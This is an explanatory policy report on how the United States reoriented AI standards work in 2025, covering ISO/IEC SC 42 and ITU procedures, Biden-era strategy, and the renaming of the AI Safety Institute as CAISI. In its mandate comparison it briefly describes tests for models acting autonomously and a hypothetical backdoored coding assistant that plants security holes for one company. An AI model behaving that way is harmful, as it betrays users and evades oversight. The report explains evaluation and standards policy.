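# The 2025 reorientation of US AI standards policy toward countering China

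## How AI standards are made and what US policy was before 2025

In 2025 the US government changed its goals for technical standards for artificial intelligence. Under President Biden, federal agencies had treated AI standards mainly as a way to make the technology trustworthy and keep world markets open. President Trump's second administration put security, competitiveness and the spread of American technology first. The Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In July the White House published an AI Action Plan directing the State and Commerce departments to counter Chinese and other authoritarian influence in international bodies. How much of this was new depends on how those bodies work, who holds the American vote in them, and what the US government was already doing about China.

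### What a standard is and how it gains force

A standard is an agreed technical document on how to define, build, test or manage something. The formal definition in NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) also requires that the document rest on consensus and that a recognised body approve it. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency.) A de facto standard is a technology or practice that people follow because so many others already use it, and it meets neither of these conditions.

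One example from AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and regular checks by which an organisation keeps control of the AI it builds or uses. An outside auditor can inspect the organisation and issue a certificate. The certificate covers how the organisation manages its AI, not how well any particular model performs on a test, because 42001 sets no score for models to reach. A companion standard published in July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, specifies what auditors must know about AI and how they must conduct the audit, since it would otherwise be hard to tell a careless auditor's certificate from a careful one's.

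Much of the work on AI standards concerns management and vocabulary, unlike in telecommunications. Two phones cannot connect unless their makers follow the same specification, and a company whose patented method is included in that specification collects licence fees from the other makers. AI systems mostly work without such shared interfaces. NIST accordingly described AI standards as having a "trailing edge" function, meaning that they help people agree on terms, governance and measurement for technology that is already spreading. It allowed for exceptions, such as common formats for datasets or for access to models. But arguments about the commercial stakes of standards often draw on the history of mobile networks, which applies only partly to AI.

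Following a standard is voluntary by default, and the most direct way for a standard to gain force is through law. The clearest example in AI is in the European Union, where the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards supporting the EU's AI Act. When EU law refers to such a "harmonised" standard, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities start by assuming that its product meets the matching legal requirement. The company may prove compliance another way, but it has to do the work and bear the expense itself. As NIST noted, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law, even though following them is voluntary.

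Procurement rules and contracts can also make a standard compulsory in practice, with less formality. If a government department buys AI software only from suppliers with a 42001 certificate, any company that wants the department's business must meet the standard. A bank can impose the same requirement on its vendors through its contracts.

Trade law also pushes governments toward international standards. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist, unless the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate means to a legitimate aim. A regulation that pursues such an aim and follows the international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. If a government departs from the standard, it may have to justify that choice in a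 dispute. For example, if a country required every seller of AI hiring software to run an AI management system of the country's own design, its trading partners could ask why it had not based the requirement on ISO/IEC 42001.

The definition of an international standard therefore matters a good deal. A WTO committee has set out six principles for developing one: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. ISO and IEC based their procedures on these principles. Firms whose existing practice matches an international standard have an advantage in every market that adopts it, so governments have good reason to care who writes it.

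### How SC 42 and ITU write standards

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, or SC 42, is the joint committee of ISO and IEC that writes international standards on AI. The *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the committee had 49 national standards bodies as participating members and 26 as observing members, and that it had published 40 documents and had 61 projects under way. Wael William Diab, an American, chairs the committee, and ISO lists his term as ending at the end of 2027. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) provides the secretariat. Two of the leaders of the five standing working groups come from Ireland, and the other three come from the United States, Japan and China.

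ISO/IEC (2026) set out the procedure in the 21st edition of their Directives, the first to give both organisations a single set of rules. A standard begins as a proposal, which can come from a national body, the committee's secretariat, another committee, the senior officers and management boards of ISO and IEC, or an outside organisation with the closest grade of liaison status. The ITU, the OECD and the European Commission all hold that status with SC 42, and one of the committee's current projects came from the OECD. A company cannot propose a standard in its own name, so it has to persuade its national body or another eligible proposer to do so.

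The proposer nominates a project leader and supplies a first draft, or at least an outline. Participating members then vote, normally over 12 weeks. In a committee of SC 42's size, the proposal needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and at least five of those in favour must also commit experts to the work.

Those experts draft the standard in a working group. The participating members appoint them, but under the rules each expert acts in a personal capacity, and the group decides by consensus rather than by vote. When the group has an acceptable draft, the committee circulates it to all members for at least eight weeks of comment. The chair then judges whether the members have reached consensus. ISO/IEC define consensus as the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues by any important part of the interests concerned, and they add that sustained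 opposition "is not akin to a right to veto." The leadership must hear the objectors and try to satisfy them, but it does not have to succeed.

The draft then goes to a formal 12-week vote, called the enquiry, among all national bodies in ISO and IEC, including those outside the committee. A draft that passes goes straight to publication if it needs no technical changes. If it does need them, the chair normally sends a final draft to a second vote, lasting six weeks, under the same rules. A project that has not reached this final stage within 36 months lapses automatically, but the committee can ask for one extension of up to a year.

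A draft must pass two tests. At least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members must be in favour, and no more than one-quarter of all votes cast may be against. Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes that arrive without technical comments. Take a draft on which 40 participating members vote and nobody else does, with 29 for and 11 against. Two-thirds of 40 is just under 27, so 29 is enough for the first test. One-quarter of 40 is 10, so 11 is one too many for the second, and the draft fails with 72.5 percent support. Small changes at the margin then matter a good deal:

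| Votes counted | In favour, among participating members | Against, among all votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 participating members: 29 for, 11 against | 72.5% | 27.5% | Fails the one-quarter test |
| One opponent abstains: 29 for, 10 against | 74.4% | 25.6% | Fails the one-quarter test |
| One opponent switches sides: 30 for, 10 against | 75% | 25% | Passes |
| Two opponents abstain: 29 for, 9 against | 76.3% | 23.7% | Passes |
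| 30 participating members split 19 to 11, and 20 outside countries vote for | 63.3% | 22% | Fails the two-thirds test |

When only participating members vote, the one-quarter test alone decides the result, since a draft with at most 25 percent against must have at least 75 percent in favour. The two-thirds test matters when non-participants also vote, as in the last row. It stops them from passing a draft without enough support from the countries that worked on it.

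Each country has one vote, whatever its size. If all 49 participating members of SC 42 voted and nobody else did, it would take 13 negative votes to block a draft. China or the United States would therefore need 12 allies to block a draft and 36 to pass one. If a draft fails, the committee can revise it and try again, or publish it as a technical specification, which is less authoritative.

So a country can gain more influence by getting involved before the vote. It can propose the project, write the first draft, send experts to every meeting, and get its people appointed as project leaders and convenors. ISO/IEC require people in these leading posts to act "in a purely international capacity", without a national position. This requirement limits open favouritism but does little to reduce the advantage of having written the draft that others comment on.

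The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are governments. Companies take part by paying to join one of its sectors. In the sector that writes standards, which the ITU calls Recommendations, a government or member company can propose new work in a written contribution. A study group decides whether to take it on and appoints an editor, and engineers from companies and ministries draft the text together.

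The ITU then has two routes to approval. Most technical texts go out for a four-week last call for comments and are approved without a meeting if no one raises a substantive objection. If a text has policy or regulatory implications, the study group must first consult all member governments, and the governments present at the deciding meeting must then approve it without opposition. Companies can argue their case at every stage, but only governments' positions count in a formal decision.

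The ITU's AI work has been narrower than SC 42's. In 2024, NIST described it as relating primarily to using AI to make telecommunications networks more efficient, though NIST's accompanying project list also included specifications for AI cloud platforms, smart factories and automated customer service.

### Who acts for the United States, and for China

The American vote in ISO and IEC is held by ANSI, a private non-profit organisation, rather than by the US government. Five engineering societies and three federal agencies set up ANSI in the early twentieth century, and it takes part only in fields where American interests have indicated support. For each committee, a technical advisory group of interested parties settles the American position. ANSI (2025) names the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), an industry-led standards body, as the administrator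 of the group for SC 42.

Most of the participants listed on INCITS's undated *Artificial Intelligence* page are companies, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia. The others include NIST, the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the National Security Agency, a few universities and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks. Futurewei, the American research subsidiary of the Chinese company Huawei, is also listed.

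Industry leads this work, ANSI represents the United States, and NIST provides support. NIST does the measurement research that standards later draw on, coordinates the positions of federal agencies, trains newcomers, and sends its own experts to meetings, where they participate on the same terms as everyone else. The ITU is an exception because the government itself is the member, and the State Department leads the American delegation. Officials can therefore carry out a White House instruction to "counter" a rival themselves in the ITU, but in SC 42 they have to convince the participating companies.

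The Chinese government directs standards-making from the top down. NIST's *USG National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technology (CET)*, a set of undated briefing slides, describes a central government agency, the Standardization Administration of China, which issues national standards and coordinates those of industrial sectors and localities. The agency is also China's member body in ISO and casts its vote there. In 2018 it began a research programme on standards strategy whose aims included more Chinese participation and leadership in international bodies and more standards from the Chinese private sector. The last aim suggests that companies still do much of the work under state direction. NIST observed that a government with a larger role in standards can more easily use them to help its industries compete or to gain influence over other countries. Europe's system also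 involves more government direction than the American one, as the Commission's request for AI Act standards illustrates, so state involvement alone is a poor test of whether a country is abusing the process.

### What Washington wanted before 2025

US standards policy already addressed China in May 2023, when the Biden White House published the *United States Government National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2023), which covers AI along with other technologies such as semiconductors and quantum computing. The strategy opens with a warning that "strategic competitors" were trying to influence international standards to advance "their military-industrial policies and autocratic objectives". It later alleges that the People's Republic of China used foreign investment and economic coercion to win support for its proposals, and steered work toward standards bodies where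 it could expect the most influence. According to the strategy, China also promoted prescriptive standards, often through proxy companies, to entrench market dominance regardless of the standards' technical merit.

The document gives little evidence for these serious accusations. The White House cited no proposal, vote or committee, and it hedged the charge of coercion by writing that China "is seen as" behaving this way. Its figures are about the US position in standards bodies. NIST data from 2019 on a selection of committees showed US organisations leading participation in the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also writes standards, but far behind in the ITU's standards sector. American-held leadership positions in ISO fell by 10 percent between 2016 and 2021. Both sets of figures cover technology in general, so neither shows what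 was happening in AI.

The strategy's remedy was for the United States to participate more in setting standards. Its four objectives were investment in research, participation, a trained workforce, and what the White House called "integrity and inclusivity". It promised more federal money for research that feeds into standards, fewer obstacles for American companies, closer coordination with allies, and help for developing countries to take part. It explicitly rejected copying the Chinese model and called on the United States to strengthen its private sector-led approach "rather than abandon it, as many autocratic nations would like to see."

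US export controls restrict what American companies may share with firms on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that includes Huawei, and a technical discussion in a standards meeting can count as sharing. In 2022 the Commerce Department loosened the rule. According to NIST's slides, companies could now release certain low-level technology to most listed firms without a licence, provided they did so in standards work meant for publication. The stated purpose was to advance national security and technological leadership by keeping American industry involved in standards work. On this view, American companies had to be able to talk to Chinese engineers in order to compete with China in standards.

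President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI, on October 30, 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to report safety-test results to the government and directed NIST to write guidelines for testing. It also told the Commerce Department to draw up a plan for promoting AI standards internationally, guided by the 2023 strategy and NIST's framework for managing AI risk. The order's foreign policy instructions differed in tone from the strategy, telling agencies to promote AI safety and security principles with other nations, "including our competitors".

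The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute within days of the order and placed it inside NIST. NIST said the institute and a companion consortium of outside organisations existed to build the science necessary for safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The institute was not a regulator and could not compel anyone to submit a model. In August 2024 it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release, for joint research on capabilities, risks and ways to reduce those risks. It published its first evaluations that November and December, covering Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. It worked with its British counterpart to test, among other things, whether the models could assist with cyberattacks and dangerous biology.

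Understanding what came later requires distinguishing the "safety" in "AI Safety Institute" from security. Safety covers harm from a system's failures, from misuse, or from a loss of human control, while security covers attack, espionage and hostile foreign use. A medical chatbot that recommends the wrong dose is a safety problem, and a foreign intelligence service that steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) is a security problem. A model that helps someone write malware is a safety problem because it is being misused, and it is also a security problem if that person works for a hostile state.

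The institute's early tests fell largely in this overlap. In November 2024 it also set up a task force on AI risks to national security, with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, among others. The institute was working on security well before security became part of its public justification, so a change in its label is weak evidence that its testing changed.

In July 2024, NIST published the standards plan that the executive order had called for, after receiving more than 65 comments on an initial request for information and 57 on a draft. The plan partly expanded a 2019 federal plan from Trump's first term. It has four aims: standards with a sound scientific basis, standards that reflect needs around the world, an open and consensus-driven process, and stronger international relationships. Much of its substance is a ranking of topics by how ready they are for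 standardization.

NIST's first tier covered topics it considered urgent and at least partly ready for standardization: terminology, methods of testing and measurement, the labelling of AI-generated content, risk management, security and privacy, disclosure about systems and data, training-data practices, and incident response. The second tier covered topics that needed more scientific work, such as measuring how much energy models use. The third included explaining why a model produced a given output, because researchers had not yet established how useful the existing techniques were.

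The order of the list reflects a concern about timing. NIST argued that if a committee writes a standard before the science exists, the result may be unhelpful or even technically incoherent. If it waits too long, the technology moves on, or dominant companies have already built around something else. Few standards dealt with measurement, so a regulator could find plenty of guidance on managing AI safety but rather little on determining whether a model was safe. In June 2024, only 3 of SC 42's 28 published projects and 4 of its 33 projects in progress focused on measurement.

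The plan is much milder about rivals than the 2023 strategy. It names China once, in a passage on how the American system relies more on industry than the Chinese or European systems do. It devotes far more space to human rights and to the absence of low- and middle-income countries from AI standards work. It likewise assigns the State Department the tasks of raising AI standards in diplomatic meetings, translating documents, and paying for training in partner countries.

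The concern about China had not gone away, since the plan took the 2023 strategy as one of its two guides and repeated its case for open, private sector-led processes. But a reader of the plan alone would not conclude that countering China was the point of American standards policy. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the order behind the plan, in January 2025, but NIST issued a new version of the plan that April. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025) describes the changes as "minor editorial updates", and its abstract does not mention the order.

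The last part of Biden-era policy was diplomatic. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, and the American institute served as its first chair. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network has no power to approve standards. Its members planned to compare methods for testing advanced models, and they began with a trial evaluation of Meta's Llama 3.1 to see how closely their results agreed. Such work can later contribute to formal standards, because a test that ten governments already run the same way is easier to adopt as a standard. China was not a member, although it had signed the declaration on AI safety at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain a year earlier.

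## From the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, January to June 2025

### The repeal and Executive Order 14179

Two months after the San Francisco meeting, Trump began to undo the policy behind it. On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, he revoked Executive Order 14110 along with 77 other orders and memoranda. In the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), he justified the revocations by citing diversity programmes, border policy, climate policy and the burden of regulation on business, but gave no reason specific to AI.

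The repeal ended the requirement that developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) pointed out that it did not close the AI Safety Institute. The most detailed list of the institute's duties was in a separate national security memorandum from October 2024. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, has an unofficial copy, *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024). Trump did not revoke the memorandum that day, but he told his National Security Advisor to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to rescind.

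On January 23 Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It calls for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" but defines neither term. It gave senior White House officials 180 days to produce an action plan, which became the AI Action Plan of July 2025.

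Trump also ordered his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, and his National Security Advisor to review all actions agencies had taken under Biden's Executive Order 14110 and identify any that conflicted with the dominance policy or hindered it. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed.

The order gives no criteria for what counts as an obstacle. Officials could have treated the institute's testing of new models as a burden on American developers or as a contribution to national security, one of the order's three purposes. The order also does not mention China, NIST, the institute or technical standards. In January 2025 the administration had a goal of dominance in AI generally but had not yet connected it to standards bodies.

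### Vice President Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy to foreign governments on February 11 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He opened by saying that he had not come to talk about AI safety: "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity" (Shivaram, 2025). Later in the speech, he said that the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025).

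Vance listed four priorities, summarised in the law firm Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025). The administration would keep American AI the "gold standard" worldwide, avoid excessive regulation, remove ideological bias from AI, and pursue AI growth that favours workers. Testing models for dangerous capabilities was not among the four, but Vance did not announce an end to it.

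The phrase "gold standard" describes a de facto standard and has little to do with standards bodies. In the longer passages in the Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025), Vance explained that he wanted the United States to be the "partner of choice" for foreign countries and businesses as they expand their use of AI. If a foreign health ministry builds its services on an American model, its hospitals and suppliers will tend to adapt to that model's formats and rules without any committee vote. The government can support this outcome through trade promotion and diplomacy, without having to win arguments in SC 42.

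The American Bazaar reported that Vance accused some authoritarian regimes in the speech of stealing AI and using it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda. He promised to block such efforts and to protect American AI and chips from theft. CyberScoop (2025) concluded that innovation and competition with China would be bigger priorities for the administration. But much of the speech concerned friendly countries. The Associated Press (2025) described Vance's warning about excessive regulation as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. More than 60 nations signed a joint statement at the summit. The United States did not, but neither did Britain, so the refusal alone did not isolate Washington from its allies.

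### Departures and threatened layoffs

The institute had no say in this change of direction and was without a director by the time of the speech. Elizabeth Kelly, who had led it since early 2024, left on February 5. Dastin reported for Reuters that her departure left the institute's direction under Trump uncertain. Kelly had overseen the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and the cooperation with safety institutes abroad. Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* reports that the administration also kept the institute's staff away from the Paris summit.

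A few weeks earlier, at the start of the year, Laurie Locascio had stepped down as director of NIST to head ANSI, the private body that casts the American vote in ISO. NIST was still waiting for her successor.

On February 19, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Biometric Update put the number at 497, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half of the staff working on subsidies for semiconductor factories. These were planned dismissals, and neither Meyer nor Biometric Update reported how many people lost their jobs.

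The plan targeted employees on probation, which in federal agencies usually lasts for the first year. Most of the institute's staff were still on probation because the institute was so new, and Meyer wrote that the cuts might be fatal to it. The semiconductor programme was vulnerable for the same reason. Some people feared that the administration was deliberately dismantling the institute. Because a rule that selects the newest employees would have hit any recently created unit, the reported cuts are weak evidence of a decision against AI safety in particular. They suggest more strongly that nobody with influence over the cuts had yet decided to protect the institute.

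Opponents of the cuts made arguments about competition as well as safety. Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the cuts "a gift to China". Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, another advocacy group, said they would deprive the country of the "eyes and ears" it needed to notice when AI might create nuclear or biological dangers. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, said that closing the institute would do nothing to make American AI companies more competitive. All three were commenting on the layoffs in February, before the institute was renamed in June.

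At his confirmation hearing as Commerce Secretary in late January, Howard Lutnick called NIST "an essential hub of knowledge" and praised its approach to cybersecurity, in which the government helps write standards that companies adopt voluntarily. He wanted the same "light-touch model" for AI, with standards set "so the world heeds our standards". About four months later, he put the idea of American standards for the world into the renamed center's instructions.

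NIST's vacancies continued into June, when it still had an acting director, Craig Burkhardt. *NIST Announcements* (Burkhardt, 2025), the slides he presented to an advisory committee on June 10, lists seven changes among the agency's senior staff. Six of the seven people held their posts in an acting capacity, including the head of the Standards Coordination Office. Temporary appointees therefore filled much of the agency's leadership while the administration was promising dominance in international standards.

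### The March change to the consortium agreement

In early March 2025, NIST sent members of the institute's consortium a new version of the cooperative research and development agreement, the contract under which outside organisations work with a federal laboratory. The agreement describes the kind of contribution the institute wants from members. By NIST's count, the consortium had brought together more than 280 organisations to develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI. NIST reoriented the consortium again in 2026.

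NIST removed the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the agreement. Reports differ slightly on where the terms had appeared. Biometric Update wrote that NIST told the scientists to remove them from their objectives. B&T, an Australian trade magazine relying on a report in *Wired*, wrote that NIST dropped them from the skills it expects of members. The second version describes a smaller change, since a company could keep studying AI safety without the institute asking for that expertise.

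NIST also removed language from the earlier agreement that encouraged members to find and fix discriminatory behaviour in models relating to gender, race, age or economic inequality. It dropped a reference to developing tools that track misinformation. In their place it added the aim of reducing "ideological biases", which repeats the wording of Executive Order 14179 and matches one of Vance's four priorities.

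Methods for measuring the kind of bias NIST had dropped were fairly advanced, while the kind it had added still had no agreed measure. To check a hiring model for age discrimination, a researcher can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's date of birth and compare the scores. Checking a chatbot for ideological bias is harder because the researcher first has to decide what a neutral answer to a disputed political question would be, and people with different politics will disagree about that.

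The institute's work on bias and misinformation had also attracted suspicion from outside government. In March 2025 Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal organisation, asked NIST to release all communications between the institute's staff and consortium members that contained terms such as "misinformation", "disinformation" or "harmful bias". The request is not evidence that the institute censored anybody, but it helps explain what Lutnick may have meant by "censorship" three months later.

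### Lutnick's statement of June 3

Lutnick announced on June 3, 2025, that he would turn the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, a name that lasted until autumn 2026. The center would remain within NIST. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) briefly justifies the change and lists six tasks.

The justification is the weakest part. Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He gave no example, and the charge fits poorly because the institute was not a regulator and could not remove anything a person or chatbot said. Biden's October 2024 memorandum also listed freedom of expression among the rights that the institute's tests should protect where appropriate, so the old mandate already allowed the institute to investigate whether AI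 models suppress lawful opinions, if that was his concern.

The statement is also hard to follow because Lutnick used the word "standards" for several things. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, apparently meaning the censorship and regulations he had mentioned in the previous sentence. He then promised that AI systems would remain secure "to our national security standards", which sounds like government requirements. Carvao (2025), a technology policy specialist at Harvard Kennedy School, called this language "somewhat contradictory" the following day. Only the list of tasks deals with standards in the ordinary technical sense.

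The word "safety" appears in the statement only as part of the institute's old name, while "security" appears throughout. The department also said CAISI would work with its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls.

### The six tasks compared with the institute's

Comparing the two mandates shows more than the change in vocabulary does. The main source for the institute's mandate is the October 2024 memorandum. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, from May 2024, adds three broad goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to spread good practice, and to support institutions and coordination around AI safety. The table below numbers CAISI's six tasks in the order of the June statement and splits some tasks because their parts fared differently. "New" marks a task found in neither the memorandum nor the three goals.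 "Dropped" means only that the June list omits the task, since a press statement cannot repeal a presidential memorandum.

| CAISI, June 2025 | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| General role: industry's primary point of contact in government | The same role | Kept |
| 1. Write guidelines to measure and improve the security of AI systems | Guidance on safety, security and trustworthiness | Narrowed |
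| 1. Help industry develop voluntary standards | Consortium work on guidelines and standards for AI measurement | Kept |
| 2. Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Kept |
| 2. Lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable" risks, such as cyber, biological and chemical ones | Tests for the same three risks, and also for system autonomy | Narrowed |
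| 3. Assess the capabilities of American systems | Benchmarks for science, mathematics, coding and reasoning | Kept |
| 3. Assess adversaries' systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition | No such task | New |
| 4. Look for vulnerabilities, backdoors and malign influence in adversaries' systems | No task specific to foreign systems | New |
| 5. Develop evaluation methods with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Partnership with national security agencies | Kept |
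| 6. Guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology | No such task | New |
| 6. Help NIST's Information Technology Laboratory ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards" | International coordination on AI safety | New as an aim |
| Not listed | Tests, as appropriate, for risks to privacy, equal treatment and free expression | Dropped |
| Not listed | Cooperation with a global network of safety institutes | Dropped |

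CAISI kept the institute's general role almost word for word. A Biden White House fact sheet, reproduced by The American Presidency Project, had called the institute industry's "primary port of contact" in the government. The institute had also signed voluntary agreements with industry. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* presented the first two as a way to advance "safe and trustworthy AI innovation", using a word that later appeared in CAISI's name.

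Cyber, biological and chemical tests are the most important item in the "kept" and "narrowed" rows because they were the core of the institute's work on advanced models. Nuclear risk is missing from the June list, but the memorandum had already assigned nuclear testing to the Department of Energy, so this is not a cut.

Autonomy is a real omission from the June list. The memorandum directed the institute to test whether a model could carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate the building of other models able to do so. An evaluator might, for example, give a model a computer and a target and see whether it completes a multi-step cyberattack without human help. Of the institute's official tasks, this came closest to addressing the loss of human control over AI. The words "such as" in the June list leave room for such tests, but the list limits CAISI's focus to "demonstrable" risks. Critics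 of loss-of-control scenarios often object that nobody has demonstrated them, so a director who wanted to avoid the subject could cite that limit as a reason.

In his memorandum, Biden asked for tests both before and after a company releases a model. Lutnick mentions evaluations in his June statement but doesn't specify when they take place. If a test before release finds a problem, the developer can fix it before the public gets access, while a later test mostly informs people who are already using the model. The existing agreements did provide for early access, so the change may have had no practical effect at first. Lutnick also omits the institute's duty to report its findings to the president at least once a year.

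Under the memorandum, the institute had to advise developers on harms such as the use of models to harass or impersonate people, as well as on weapons and cyberattacks. CAISI's guidelines are narrower and concern the security of AI systems. That clearly includes preventing outsiders from stealing or manipulating a company's model, but a company that wants to know whether its chatbot gives bad advice to patients may have to look elsewhere in NIST.

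The tasks marked as new in the table are mostly international. Lutnick told CAISI to assess adversaries' AI systems and to look for security flaws and foreign influence in them. One concern was backdoors, which are hidden features that make a system misbehave under certain conditions. A coding assistant with a backdoor might write sound programs for most customers but insert a security hole when a request mentions a particular company. The AI Safety Institute had the technical skills for this work, but its instructions referred to frontier models and American developers without singling out foreign products. CAISI published its first test of a Chinese model in September 2025.

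Some of these tasks were new to the institute but not to the government. Under the October 2024 memorandum, the president's chief economic adviser was to coordinate an assessment of the American AI industry's competitive advantage, and defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies were to publish guidance on security flaws in AI. Lutnick moved work of this kind into the unit that also tests American companies' models. CAISI thus became a source of evidence about which country is ahead as well as which models are dangerous. The two jobs use many of the same methods, but they conflict when a finding embarrasses an American company.

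CAISI's instruction to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad has no equivalent in the institute's mandate and is not mainly about China. The most prominent foreign regulation of AI in June 2025 was the EU's AI Act, and Vance had used his Paris speech to warn against that kind of regulation. The institute had spent 2024 building a network with the governments whose regulation of American firms CAISI was now meant to resist. CAISI can work with these governments and also oppose their regulations, but European officials who share test results with it may wonder whether it will argue against the EU's rules.

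The U.S. ambition to shape the rules for AI is older than the phrase "U.S. dominance of international AI standards." In May 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce said that "societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust" should write AI's rules of the road, which also excludes China by implication. But the Biden-era department spoke of a group of countries defined by shared values, while Lutnick spoke of the United States alone.

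The statement also gave CAISI no means of achieving dominance. CAISI was to work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which does much of the agency's work on AI standards, but neither of them casts the American vote in SC 42. Foreign delegates are also less likely to support a draft if its sponsor has announced that it wants to dominate the process. In practice, the task therefore added little to NIST's existing supporting role. The stated aim of dominance was new, however, and it sums up how the 2025 policy differs from the 2023 strategy, which emphasized participation.

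### Did the renaming change the substance?

Observers immediately disagreed about what the rebrand meant. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* said that the new name signalled a turn away from "safety", but that the body's primary role "appears to be more or less the same". FedScoop saw a wider pattern in which Trump's rhetoric on AI differed from Biden's but several of the activities continued. MeriTalk, another government technology outlet, read Lutnick's announcement as a sign that the rebrand would not abandon safety concerns.

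Carvao first described the change as a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. A month later, on July 3, Carvao (2025) went further and called the renaming a pivot between "two competing visions" of AI governance. The first stressed long-term risk mitigation and public accountability, while the second put innovation, speed and global competitiveness "above all". Others concluded that the government had given up on AI safety altogether.

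Although its new name drops the word "safety", CAISI kept the job of testing whether a model could help a criminal make a chemical weapon. That is still a safety problem, even if it is labeled national security.

FedScoop's judgement fits the institute's relationship with American developers well, because the same unit would go on signing voluntary agreements with them, testing their models for much the same dangers and working with the same security agencies. It fits the international work poorly. Assessing adversaries' systems, resisting foreign regulation and pursuing dominance in standards make up half or more of three of the six tasks, so they are more than small additions to an otherwise unchanged role.

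Carvao's account fits this part of the evidence better, though it draws the contrast too sharply. Competitiveness clearly became a higher priority, and the omission of autonomy supports the point about long-term risk. But the tests for weapons and cyberattacks would make little sense if speed mattered above all else. The institute also never provided much public accountability, since the annual report that Biden required went to the president, not to the public. Biden's officials also rejected the choice between safety and innovation, arguing that safety makes innovation possible.

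The dispute over how much safety work the government abandoned comes partly from treating safety as one subject, when the answer depends on which part of it a person cares about most. Tests for catastrophic misuse continued. The government dropped work on discrimination and misinformation from its official aims, mostly in March, before it announced the institute's new name. The mandate no longer explicitly included loss of control, but the government did not ban research on it.

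The June statement is good evidence of how the administration wanted to describe CAISI, but only fair evidence of what the center would do. It lists tasks without giving a budget, staffing level or order of priority. Under the same mandate, CAISI could assign most of its staff to testing American models before release or to evaluating Chinese ones.

### The British institute's change of name

Britain had made a similar change four months earlier. On February 14, 2025, three days after Vance's speech, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among its concerns, and announces a new team on criminal misuse. The institute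 would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". But Kyle said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

The reaction was also familiar. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, among those worried about the change.

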